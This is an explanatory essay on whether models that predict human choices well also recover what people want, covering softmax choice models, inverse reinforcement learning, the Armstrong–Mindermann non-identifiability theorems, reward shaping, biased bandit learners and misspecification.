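# Predictive fit and preference recovery when learning from noisy human choices

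## Predicting a choice and inferring a preference

Preference inference is the attempt to work out what a person wants from what they do. Economists have used it to study shoppers and commuters for decades. Computer scientists took it up around 2000 as a way to give a machine a goal that nobody knows how to write down. The data are records of choices, such as the routes a driver took, the products a shopper bought, or the chatbot answers a reader marked as better. A researcher may use such a record to predict what the person will do next, or to estimate what the person wants well enough for somebody to act on it for that person's benefit.

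*Predictive fit* is how well a model forecasts a person's choices. *Preference recovery* is how closely the model's estimate of what the person wants matches what they actually want. The two can differ because people do not always choose what serves them. They hurry, forget things and take whatever is at the top of a list. A model can learn these habits and forecast very well without separating them from what the person wants. It is therefore hard to know when good fit is evidence of good recovery.

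Fit is easier to measure than recovery because the choices are on record. Steinhardt and Evans, two machine-learning researchers, write about teaching human values to machines and point out that those values are "never directly observed". *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) defines several ways to score recovery, including whether the estimated preferences would lead to the same behaviour as the true ones, and the distance between the two sets of preferences. Every such score requires knowing the true preferences. A mathematician can stipulate them and a programmer can build them into a simulated person, but shops and websites have no record of their customers' true preferences.

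### Utility, error and the score of fit

A *utility function* gives each option a number, higher for options that the person wants more. Machine-learning researchers call the same thing a *reward function*. Somebody with fixed utilities who always took the best option would make the same choice every time. Real people don't, so a model also needs a rule that turns utilities into probabilities. The usual one is the *softmax rule*, which also goes by the names multinomial logit and Boltzmann rationality:

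P(a) = exp(u(a)/σ) / Σ exp(u(b)/σ)

Here u(a) is the utility of option a, the sum runs over all the options b, and σ sets how random the choices are. As σ shrinks towards zero, the person almost always takes the best option, and as it grows, all the options become almost equally likely. With only two options, A and B, the log-odds of choosing A, ln(P(A)/P(B)), equal (u(A) − u(B))/σ. So choice probabilities carry information only about differences in value, as Rawat and Rust (2026) stress in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Adding ten to both utilities leaves the probabilities unchanged. Doubling the utilities and σ together also leaves them unchanged, which is why modellers often set σ to 1.

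An *error model* is an explicit account of how a person's choices depart from what would serve their preferences. The randomness in the softmax rule can be read in two ways, and the rule is an error model on only one of them. In the economic tradition that Rawat and Rust survey, the person always picks the best option, and the random part stands for considerations that the person sees and the researcher does not. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), used the same formula but treated the randomness as error. Suppose a diner orders meat on seven nights out of ten and fish on three. The forecast is 70% meat on either reading. On the economists' reading, fish was the better dinner on those three nights, and a waiter who brought meat instead would leave the diner worse off, whereas if the fish orders were mistakes, the diner would be better off with the meat.

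The standard measure of fit is the *log-likelihood*, which is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to the choices the person made. Scores are negative, and closer to zero is better. If a person picks A 70 times out of 100, a model that gives A a 70% probability scores about −61, a coin-flip model scores −69, and an overconfident model that gives A a 90% probability scores −76. Maximum likelihood estimation, the most common way to fit these models, chooses the utilities that maximize this score.

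A model can do well on the choices it was fitted to simply by memorising their quirks. A *held-out test* guards against this by scoring the model on unseen choices from the same kind of situation. Rawat and Rust cite a 2008 model of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh that correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes in a held-out sample. A *counterfactual test* is more demanding because it scores the model on the choices people make after someone changes the situation, for example by setting a new price, closing a road or altering a layout.

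### One record of choices, two explanations

Suppose a person chooses between the same two options on a screen many times, always with A on top, and picks A 70% of the time. The log-odds of picking A are ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. We will consider two models of this person, both with σ = 1.

In the *preference-only model*, the person values A above B by 0.85, and position has no effect. In the *position model*, the person values B above A by 0.5, but being on top adds 1.35 to the log-odds of choosing an option. With A on top, the log-odds of choosing A are −0.5 + 1.35 = 0.85, the same as in the preference-only model.

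Both models give A a probability of 70% on every occasion, so they have the same log-likelihood on any record that this screen could produce. More choices from this screen would not distinguish them, and neither would a held-out test, because the held-out choices also come from a screen with A on top. Any other combination of a utility gap in favour of A and a pull towards the top fits equally well, as long as the two add up to 0.85. Explanations that imply the same observable behaviour are called *observationally equivalent*.

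A researcher might favour the preference-only model for its simplicity, but a perfect fit is easy to achieve. Rawat and Rust describe a trivial estimator that always reproduces the behaviour exactly by using the logarithm of each choice probability as the reward. Here it gives a reward difference of ln 0.7 − ln 0.3 = 0.85, the same as the preference-only model. They show that in the problems they study, where today's choice affects tomorrow's options, this estimate differs from the true reward even though the fit is perfect.

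Now swap the order and put B on top. The preference-only model still predicts 70% for A. In the position model the pull works for B, the log-odds for A fall to −0.5 − 1.35 = −1.85, and the prediction is about 14%. If the person then picks A on 14 occasions out of 100, the preference-only model scores about −109 and the position model about −41. The swap also pins down both unknown numbers. Half the sum of the two log-odds, (0.85 − 1.85)/2, gives the utility gap of −0.5, and half their difference gives the pull of 1.35. (This assumes that the pull is equally strong for both options and that nothing else about the person changed in between.)

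The swap measures how strongly the top position draws the person, but it doesn't settle whether that pull reflects a preference. A pull of 1.35 is compatible with a person who values taking the first option they see, perhaps because they would rather stop than read the rest of the list. It is equally compatible with a person who is merely hasty and would rather have had B. Both people choose A 70% of the time in one order and 14% in the other.

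| Reading of the choices | A chosen, A on top | A chosen, B on top | What serves the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 70% | 70% | A |
| Pull towards the top, as haste | 70% | 14% | B in either order |
| Pull towards the top, as something valued | 70% | 14% | Whichever is on top |

An assistant choosing from the original list, with A on top, should therefore take B for the hasty person and A for the one who values the top position, but it can't tell which of them it is working for by reshuffling the list. The person might also believe that the list runs from best to worst, and beliefs, like preferences, can't be observed directly. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A model that assumes the person knew the opening hours will infer that they like walks.

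The researcher could get more evidence by asking the person, or by allowing more time and seeing whether the pull fades. But a fading pull suggests haste only if the slower choice is the one to trust, which is a further assumption about the person. A *mistake* here means a departure that the person's own preferences do not support, and there is disagreement about who decides that and how.

The same caution applies to studies that use held-out tests as evidence about preferences. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) studies language models that were instructed to follow certain priorities. It jointly estimates the preferences that their choices seem to follow and the imperfections in how they choose. The joint model predicted held-out decisions better than an ideal agent with the intended priorities, and better than a version that kept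 those priorities and let only the precision of the choices vary. This is decent evidence that the departures from the ideal agent are at least partly systematic. It is less clear that they reflect preferences, and the paper acknowledges that they may partly reflect how well its assumed utility and behavioural models account for the choices.

### When the difference matters

For many purposes, the reason behind a choice doesn't matter. A shop deciding how much of A to stock needs the 70% and can ignore the reason for it. In the early 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden, who made the softmax rule a practical tool for forecasting demand, surveyed travellers around San Francisco with his team before the BART rail system opened. They forecast that it would carry 6.3% of trips to work, while the official forecast was about 15%. The actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%. Yet McFadden later wrote in Access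 Magazine that "to some extent, we were right for the wrong reasons". The team had overestimated both people's willingness to walk to a station and how many would keep using buses. Although the ridership forecast was accurate, the error about walking would have misled a planner deciding whether stations needed car parks or feeder buses.

Predicting choices is also enough for imitation. If the aim is a machine that drives like a particular expert, it can copy the expert's habits along with the expert's goals.

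Policy changes are a harder case. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, with little variation over time, so past data don't directly show what a lower rate would do. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated car buyers' preferences under the existing tax and then computed what would happen under other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise total revenue from cars and cut emissions. If Denmark made the change, researchers could check part of that result against later sales and tax receipts. The claim that people would be better off depends on the estimated preferences being right and on the buyers' choices having served those preferences.

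The distinction matters most for an assistant that should do better than the person it helps. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues that the usual rule of "more accurate models are better" does not hold here, because a perfectly accurate model of a person produces only a perfect mimic. To improve on the person, the assistant needs an error model, which in his view "isn't an afterthought" because it specifies which parts of the person's behaviour to keep and which to discard.

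In the display-order example, suppose the hasty reading is true, so that B is better by 0.5. A mimic facing the original screen takes A 70% of the time and loses 0.35 per choice on average. An assistant with the right error model takes B and loses nothing. But an assistant that relies on the preference-only model takes A every time and loses 0.5. Acting on the wrong estimate is worse here than copying the person's choices, including the mistakes, even though the estimate fitted the record perfectly.

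Christiano grants that simple error models have been good enough in narrow domains where people act more or less rationally, such as driving from one place to another, but he doubts that they would be good enough for designing a city or running a company. Chatbot training already uses a model of human choices for more than prediction. In the standard method, people compare pairs of answers, developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, and further training pushes the chatbot towards answers with high reward. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, notes that the reward model is a two-option softmax fitted by log-likelihood. He argues that optimising it is not welfare analysis unless there is some further reason to interpret the learned reward as a measure of welfare.

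### Revealed preference, random utility and inverse reinforcement learning

The practice of inferring preferences from choices goes back to Paul Samuelson, who complained in a 1938 article in *Economica* that economists had discredited utility as a psychological concept but still relied on it. His alternative came to be called revealed preference. Hands, in *The Road to Rationalization*, a history of consumer theory, describes its core as a consistency requirement: someone who chooses A when B is available will choose B only when A is not. According to Hands, the original intention was to remove mental states from consumer theory altogether. On that strict view, there is no gap between choice and preference, since preference is just a name for a consistent pattern of choice. The person at the screen does not meet the consistency requirement, because they take B 30% of the time when A is available.

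Random utility theory made room for such people. McFadden drew on work by Thurstone, Marschak and Luce, and started from the idea that people with different tastes choose differently among the same options. The share of a population choosing each option then depends predictably on costs and other attributes, and a researcher can estimate the underlying utilities by maximum likelihood. The purpose was forecasting. In the *Access* article McFadden accepted that people are less consistent than the theory assumes, and classed most of the reasons as "mistakes in perception". He thought the forecasts would often be approximately right anyway, because people learn rules that protect them from misperceptions, such as adding up the distances on a map before a trip. If that is generally true, a model that predicts choices well should also recover preferences fairly well. His example is plausible, but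 it concerns a familiar task with quick feedback, and he himself says that perceptions influence choices most when the options are unfamiliar.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell took the inverse approach in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) because they wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to find reward functions that would let engineers build capable machines. The field later arrived at much the same softmax formulas as the economists, as Rawat and Rust show in detail. Its models have also grown very large. Rawat and Rust cite a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips.

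Ng and Russell identified the central difficulty and named it degeneracy. Any observed behaviour is optimal under a large set of reward functions, including a reward of zero for everything, which makes all behaviour equally good. They chose among these functions by preferring rewards that make the observed behaviour better than the alternatives by the widest margin. This is a sensible convention for picking one answer, but it isn't evidence that the answer is right. They also assumed that the behaviour was optimal. If people can make errors, the set grows, because a researcher can pair each candidate reward with its own account of the errors. Later impossibility theorems show how little behaviour alone narrows the set.

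## Proofs that behaviour alone does not fix preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, assume an observer who knows how the environment works and knows a person's *policy*, which is what the person would do in every possible situation. The observer can therefore predict the person's behaviour perfectly, and more data would not help. Armstrong and Mindermann then ask how far this observer can narrow down what the person wants.

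### A person as a planner and a reward

In their set-up, a person is a pair (p, R). The reward function R gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1. The *planner* p turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair is compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

By their Theorem 1, for any reward function R and any policy π, there is a planner that turns R into π. To prove this, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π. The observed behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

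The hasty person in the display-order example wants B more than A by 0.5 but feels a pull of 1.35 towards whichever option is on top. Without randomness, this person always takes the top option, because 1.35 is greater than 0.5. At least five pairs produce exactly that policy.

| Planner | Reward | What serves the person |
|---|---|---|
| Hasty: adds 1.35 to the top option, then takes the highest | 0.5 for B, 0 for A | B |
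| Indifferent: takes the top option whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the top option, 0 for the other | The top option |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the top option, 0 for the other | The bottom option |
| Hasty, but reverses the sign of every reward first | −0.5 for B, 0 for A | A |

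The three middle rows are the pairs that Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate, and an observer can build them for any policy. With the indifferent planner, the person wants nothing and acts by reflex. With the greedy planner, the reward is 1 for doing whatever the person does, so they never make a mistake. The anti-greedy pair negates both the greedy planner and its reward, so the person hates everything they do and reliably picks what they hate, losing one unit of reward at every step.

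Someone might hope that an assistant could at least find a safe policy without knowing which pair is right. Armstrong and Mindermann answer this with a bound that they take from a 2017 paper by Everitt and colleagues. *Regret* is the value lost by following a policy instead of the best one for the true reward function. Whatever policy the assistant follows, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible. The reason is that the set of candidate rewards includes the negative of every reward in it. Suppose one of two options is worth 1 and the other −1, and the assistant doesn't know which is which. Committing to one of them risks a regret of 2, the maximum. Tossing a coin gives an average regret of 1 either way, and no policy guarantees less. (The paper's introduction calls the potential regret "near-maximal", which is stronger than the bound.)

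This is a worst case over all reward functions, including ones that nobody would attribute to a person. Fairly ordinary assumptions can give a much better bound. Suppose the observer can assume that the person picks the better option, apart from a bias worth at most 0.3 towards whichever option is on top. Someone who always picks the top option, whether it is A or B, then can't prefer either one by more than 0.3, so an assistant that picks either loses at most 0.3. The theorem rules out a guarantee for an observer who assumes nothing about the planner, but it gives no reason to think that an assumption like this one is false or would work badly in practice.

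Armstrong and Mindermann also show where such an assumption enters the statistics. The probability of a policy π given a reward R is a sum over planners p, P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p), which can't be computed without P(p), the prior probability of each planner. Assuming the softmax rule means putting all the prior probability on a single planner. They call assumptions of this kind *normative* because they encode a view of what counts as approximately rational, and they compare their result to Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone.

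### Whether simplicity can pick the right pair

Many hypotheses fit any body of data, and scientists usually choose among them by simplicity. Most of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper concerns whether this works for inferring preferences. They measure the complexity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A *simplicity prior* gives shorter programs more weight, typically halving the weight for each extra bit.

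Two short instructions are enough to convert the simplest pair compatible with the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. The first runs the simplest pair's planner on its reward to produce the policy, and the second encodes that policy as the degenerate pair, for example as "ignore the reward and do this". Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest compatible pair. A similar argument covers the last row of the table. Reversing the reward's sign and having the planner reverse it back takes very little code, so a reward function and its exact opposite are almost equally simple.

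How large "slightly" is depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that someone could design a language in which the program "0" outputs the intended pair and every other pair needs an enormous program. They exclude such languages by defining a language as *c-reasonable* if the operations that build the degenerate pairs and flip the signs add at most c bits, and as reasonable if c is "intuitively low enough". The propositions follow almost immediately from this definition. The definition isn't arbitrary, because finding the largest number in a list takes a short loop in any ordinary language. But the result depends on it, and they call this part semi-formal.

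Armstrong and Mindermann also need the intended pair, the one that matches human judgement about what is rational, to be clearly more complex than the degenerate ones. This is a conjecture, supported by qualitative arguments. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's mistakes would have to include the size of every such effect. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes. Slovic and Tversky (1974) asked participants about the Allais paradox, a pair of gambles on which many people's choices conflict with standard decision theory. The participants disagreed about the rational answer, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the intended pair contains a lot of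 information that isn't in the policy.

One reason to doubt that simplicity fails as completely as this suggests is that a small difference in length can make a large difference in probability. If a degenerate pair needs 20 more bits than the intended pair, a prior that halves with each bit favours the intended pair by about a million to one. The propositions allow this, since they only limit the gap to c bits. The sign-reversed pair is harder to dismiss in this way, because a few minus signs add very little length. Three extra bits would give odds of only eight to one, which is weak protection against inferring the exact opposite of what the person wants.

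The conjecture could also be wrong. A table of a lifetime's choices would be very large, and the shortest program that generates it may work by simulating a person who wants certain things and plans for them in certain flawed ways. The degenerate pairs would then be that same program with extra code added, and the intended pair would be at least as simple as they are. A defender of the conjecture can reply that the shortest program is more likely to simulate a brain, in which no component need correspond to a planner or a reward, so separating the two would still take human judgement. Proofs about program length can't settle this disagreement, because it is about how minds work.

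A further objection is that Armstrong and Mindermann's argument proves too much, because it also applies to physics. One can split the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions, then write a degenerate "law" that outputs this exact history from any initial conditions. Its program is also only slightly longer than the physicists' version, yet nobody concludes that the laws of nature are unknowable. Either the few extra bits matter, or physicists also rely on something besides program length. If physicists do rely on something else, the objection extends the argument's conclusion to physics without refuting it.

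Theorem 1 is secure, and there is a fairly strong case that we can't reliably use simplicity to tell a reward from its opposite. The claim that simplicity favours the wrong answer is much weaker because it depends on the unproved conjecture.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. Counting running time penalises the greedy pair, which must recompute the policy for each action it compares, but not the indifferent pair. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs. But an observer can get round that requirement by using the indifferent pair in half of all situations and the greedy pair in the other half.

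Evidence other than behaviour might reveal more about a person's preferences. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls with a very strong hand against a confident opponent, Bob. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to lose to Bob because she is attracted to him, and have judged from his manner that he will win. These two rewards are exact opposites but lead to the same action. Alice's algorithm would differ between the two cases, so someone who could read it might be able to tell which reward she has. They would still have to know what its variables stood for, which is much harder with a brain than with labelled code.

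### Reward shaping in softmax agents

Suppose now that the observer does know the planner. The person weighs present and future rewards correctly and chooses by the softmax rule. Much less ambiguity remains, but it doesn't vanish when today's choice affects tomorrow's options. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that a softmax agent acts in exactly the same way if its reward r changes to

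r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − β E[Φ(s′)]

Here s is the current situation, a is the action and s′ is the next situation. The discount factor β is the weight on the next period relative to this one, and Φ is any function that gives each situation a number. Adding such a term is called *reward shaping*. Kang credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar (2002) with the converse, that two rewards which produce the same softmax behaviour in the same environment can differ only by a shaping term. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved the corresponding result for machine learning in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to very general sets of situations and actions, including continuous ones.

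Cao and colleagues also explain the size of the gap by counting unknowns. With n situations and k actions in each, there are n × k rewards to find. The choice probabilities in each situation add up to one, so behaviour supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers. The remaining n unknowns, one for each situation, are the values of Φ.

Suppose, for example, that people are either gym members or not, and can switch each month. Let β be 0.9 and σ be 1. Nora is indifferent, so all her rewards are 0. Omar gets 1 for each month he remains a member, −9 for joining and 10 for leaving. His rewards are Nora's plus a shaping term, with Φ equal to 10 for members and 0 for everyone else. If he joins and stays forever, he loses 9 now and gains 1 a month from next month on, which is worth 9 today. If he joins and leaves a month later, he gets −9 + 0.9 × 10 = 0. For each of them, every plan is equally good,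 so both switch half the time.

Now suppose the gym starts turning away half its applicants at random, and Omar loses 9 by applying whether or not he gets in. Nora still applies half the time when she isn't a member, but Omar applies about 2% of the time because he now risks losing the 9 without getting in. Rawat and Rust point out more generally that rewards equivalent in one environment can imply different behaviour in another.

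Economists usually remove the ambiguity with an *anchor action*, an action in each situation whose reward the analyst takes as known, often zero. Ratios of choice probabilities give the differences in value between actions, and the anchor fixes the level of those values, so the analyst can calculate every other reward. Kang describes this as a normalisation that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor gives wrong rewards even though the model fits perfectly. The gym example supports Rawat and Rust. An analyst who sets the reward for staying put to zero recovers Nora's preferences correctly, but attributes the same indifference to Omar and predicts that he will keep applying half the time.

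Some anchors are easier to defend than others. In a 2026 study of people reading serialised fiction, described by Rawat and Rust, Lee and colleagues set the reward for quitting the series to zero. That seems reasonable, although a bored reader might find quitting a relief. Rawat and Rust also cite work showing that some predictions about changed situations are the same under all the equivalent rewards, so not every application needs an anchor.

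The other remedy is to observe behaviour under different conditions. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, determines the reward up to a constant. Watching Nora and Omar under both admission rules would be enough to tell them apart. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that two environments are too similar for this when the same change to the rewards counts as shaping in both, so that the original and the altered rewards both fit all the behaviour.

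Observing the person in more environments doesn't help with Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because their observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. Cao and colleagues' result differs because they assume a softmax planner. Without some such assumption, Omar could equally be reluctant to apply because he irrationally fears rejection, even though he would love to be a member.

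### A biased learner who looks unbiased

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that one kind of bias leaves no trace in how people's choices change as they learn. They study a multi-armed bandit, a standard model of learning by trial and error. A user repeatedly picks one of several arms, and arm k pays 1 with a fixed probability μₖ, unknown to the user, and otherwise pays 0. The user learns by Thompson sampling, which means that in each round they draw a random guess about each arm from their current beliefs, pick the arm with the highest guess, and update their beliefs on the result. The observer sees which arms the user picks but not what they pay.

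A user with a *static bias* misperceives results in a way that doesn't depend on what they believe. They register a success as a success with probability u, and a failure as a success with probability v. To this user, arm k appears to pay with probability

νₖ = uμₖ + v(1 − μₖ)

With u = 0.9 and v = 0.3, this simplifies to 0.3 + 0.6μₖ. The table shows how three arms appear to this user and to another with a much worse bias.

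| True chance of paying | As seen with u = 0.9, v = 0.3 | As seen with u = 0.3, v = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.40 |

Suppose an unbiased user has arms that actually succeed with probabilities 0.42, 0.60 and 0.78. This user and the one in the middle column start with the same beliefs, so they have the same probability of picking any given arm in the first round. Whichever arm they pick, they have the same probability of registering a success, so their beliefs after that round have the same distribution, and so do their next picks. By induction, any sequence of picks, however long, is as likely from one user as from the other. Any method of telling them apart by their picks must therefore be wrong at least half the time about one of them. An observer who starts out thinking the user is as likely to be biased as not will still think so after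 seeing any number of picks.

How much this matters depends on the bias. With u = 0.9 and v = 0.3, the arms keep their order, so an assistant that assumed the user was unbiased would still recommend the best one. It would only underestimate the gaps between arms, estimating 0.18 for a true difference of 0.3. With u = 0.3 and v = 0.8, the order reverses. The user comes to favour the arm with the lowest reward, and an assistant that made the same assumption would recommend that arm.

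The proof assumes that the observer does not see the payouts. In simulations by Biechy and colleagues, several classifiers given only the picks were right 50% of the time, as the theorem requires, but an observer who also saw the payouts could gradually tell the users apart. The theorem therefore does not cover a website that knows whether its recommended products broke or its recommended funds lost money. Biechy and colleagues think that systems in use generally can't observe the true rewards. This is plausible when the reward is the enjoyment of a film, but less so when it is the return on an investment.

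They also study *confirmation bias*, in which the more a user already believes in an arm, the more likely they are to mistake its failures for successes. Biased users can get stuck on a worse arm, as 1,824 of 4,000 did in one simulation where one arm succeeded half the time and another 80% of the time.

An observer who can interfere with the results can detect this bias if the user is already confident enough in the arm. The observer makes the arm fail several times in a row and watches what the user picks next. Suppose the user initially expects the arm to succeed 83% of the time, and this belief carries as much weight as six observations. After 16 forced failures, an unbiased user expects it to succeed 23% of the time and has probably switched to another arm. A biased user who took every failure for a success expects 95% and keeps picking it. Biechy and colleagues prove that a long enough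 run of failures pushes the error rate below any target that the user's initial confidence allows. For a target of 10%, their formula guarantees that 260 rounds are enough, but simulations needed only about 16. A gentler version, which lets users choose freely and forces a failure only when they pick the arm under test, took 27 rounds.

These figures come from a very strong bias, under which the simulated user initially recognises only about 3 failures in 10,000. With a weaker bias, under which the user initially recognises about one failure in nine, the gentler test did not reach its target within 600 rounds, although the stricter one still took only about 24. Biechy and colleagues say that forcing even 16 failures on someone would be far too disruptive in practice, and that real systems should never fabricate results. They didn't test any of this on people.

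Forced failures can be useless for detecting a static bias. If v = 0, the biased user never mistakes a failure for a success, so biased and unbiased users register every forced failure in the same way and remain indistinguishable. If v = 0.3, the two differ, because the biased user takes 30% of the forced failures for successes and the unbiased user takes none. Biechy and colleagues leave open which interventions would reliably detect such a bias, and whether an observer could detect confirmation bias from the user's choices alone, without interfering.

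## How a model that fits well gets preferences wrong

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows what a person would do in every situation and assumes nothing about the person's errors. A working analyst has a limited record of choices and makes many assumptions. The analyst chooses a family of models, finds the model in it that gives the recorded choices the highest probability, and takes the utilities from that model. Whether those utilities are wrong, and in which direction, depends on what the family can represent.

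### When utility can depend on anything

The most flexible version of the softmax rule is McFadden's *universal logit*, in which an option's utility may depend on all the other options offered. *DeepHalo* (2026) explains that it can match any pattern of choices if each utility is the log of the option's choice probability. Rawat and Rust's trivial estimator works the same way. Exponentiating the logs gives back the probabilities, which already add up to one, so the formula returns the original choice probabilities exactly.

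Suppose a commuter has changed jobs and wants to drive to the new office, but out of habit turns towards the old one on 60% of mornings. A model that fits these choices perfectly gives the old office a utility of ln 0.6 = −0.51 and the new one ln 0.4 = −0.92, so the old office ranks higher by 0.41. A self-driving car that maximised this utility would take the commuter to the old office every day. Letting the utility vary with the day of the week doesn't help. If the commuter errs on 80% of Mondays and 50% of Fridays, the old office gets a higher utility on Mondays.

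Analysts rarely use the full universal logit, which *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (2021) describes as having too many free parameters to be practical. With ten options, the ordinary softmax rule has 9 free utilities per person. A model in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (2019), which lets each option on the menu raise or lower the utility of each other option, has 89 free parameters. The universal logit has 4,097 because it fits a separate set of utilities for every possible menu. Given enough data, choosing a model by fit alone favours the most flexible models, whose utilities can absorb any habit that depends on the menu.

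Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus prove in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) that the same construction works when today's choice affects tomorrow's options. With this reward, the value of the future is the log of the sum of the choice probabilities, which is ln 1 = 0 in every situation. The agent therefore gains nothing by looking ahead and chooses each action with its observed probability.

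van der Laan and colleagues also show that this reward is more useful than it looks. If the person really does follow the softmax rule, it differs from the true reward only by a shaping term, and it gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, provided that the environment and the discount factor stay the same. That is enough to compare, say, two treatment plans without ever pinning down the reward itself. But the theorem applies to the commuter only if turning towards the old office 60% of the time means liking the old office better. It assumes the step from behaviour to preference, so it can't justify that step.

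### When the model leaves something out

An analyst who restricts the utilities faces a different problem, misspecification. Steinhardt, in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, calls a model well-specified if some setting of its parameters matches the true process, and misspecified if none does. As the data grow, maximising predictive accuracy recovers the right parameters for a well-specified model, subject to some technical conditions, but not for a misspecified one.

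Let p(a) be the true probability of each choice and q(a) the probability under the model. Over a long record, the average log-likelihood per choice approaches

Σ p(a) ln q(a) = −H(p) − KL(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of the choices, which measures how random they are, and the analyst can't change it. KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/q(a)) is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and positive otherwise. Maximum likelihood therefore picks the model in the family with the smallest divergence from the data. Because the divergence compares choice probabilities and doesn't include the true utilities, the chosen model's utilities can be far from the true ones.

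Steinhardt gives the example of an analyst who models drink purchases without knowing the outdoor temperature. Suppose half of all days are warm, and a café customer picks a cold drink over a hot one on 90% of warm days and 20% of cool days. Suppose also that the café puts tables outside on 80% of warm days and 20% of cool days, and that the tables don't affect what the customer wants.

| What the utility may depend on | Advantage of the cold drink in utility | Log-likelihood per 100 choices |
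|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 on every day | −69 |
| Tables outside | 1.15 with tables, −0.66 without | −60 |
| Temperature (the true cause) | 2.20 on warm days, −1.39 on cool days | −41 |

The first model estimates that the two utilities are close together. It treats a strong taste that depends on the weather as near indifference with a lot of noise, and its estimate is wrong on every day of the year. The second model attributes the effect of the temperature to the tables. It scores better than the first, and would also do so in a held-out test at the same café, because the tables there are correlated with the weather. But if the owner put tables out on a cool day to sell cold drinks, the model would predict that the customer takes one 76% of the time, when the true figure is still 20%. Steinhardt adds that the missing cause may instead make the analyst more uncertain about the utilities,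 and he expects some mixture of these effects in practice. He gives timber auctions as a more important case, because predicting bids under a new auction design requires knowing what the timber is worth to the bidders.

Researchers disagree about how much a slightly wrong model of human choices harms reward inference. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one result on each side. The negative result applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any data set and any margin, however small, they construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour stays within that margin of the assumed model in every situation. The recorded actions are the ones this person is most likely to take, yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half of the largest possible. The construction changes the person's probabilities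 only at the exact actions in the data, and Hong and colleagues call it adversarial and unlikely in practice.

More hopefully, they prove that if the log-probabilities of actions are strongly concave in the reward parameters, the expected squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the divergence between the person and the model. Roughly, this condition, called strong log-concavity, says that making chocolate more rewarding never pushes a person who already prefers chocolate towards vanilla. They show that even a simple navigation problem can violate it. They also assume that the data would identify the true reward if the human model were right. Skalse and Abate (2024) are less hopeful. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, they derive necessary and sufficient conditions for the error to stay below a given threshold, and conclude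 that very mild misspecification can produce very large errors in the reward.

Even where the bound holds, an analyst can't use good fit to show that the error is small. The divergence in the bound compares the person's behaviour with what the model predicts at the *true* reward, whereas fit is measured at the *estimated* reward. In the display-order example, the preference-only model fits the hasty person perfectly with the wrong utilities. With the right ones, it would predict A only 38% of the time instead of 70%, a divergence of 0.21. Calculating that figure requires knowing what the person wants. The bound does give a reason to improve error models, since a better model tightens the guarantee.

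### A goal that appears on one day in a hundred

A wrong explanation can also score better than the right one even when both are available to the model. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts the right action 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal could be right every time, but small errors elsewhere in it can easily reduce its accuracy by more than it gains on day 100.

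The log-likelihood gives a similar result. Suppose the enjoyment model assigns a 99% probability to the boring task every day. It scores 99 × ln 0.99 + ln 0.01, or about −5.6. A second model has the right goal and the right plan but slightly overestimates how often the person slacks off, so it gives the action the person actually takes a 94% probability every day. It scores 100 × ln 0.94, or about −6.2, which is worse. To score better than the enjoyment model, it would have to give the actual action a probability of at least 94.6% on average. Yet an assistant that relied on the enjoyment model would offer more boring tasks to this person, who wants a quicker way to finish.

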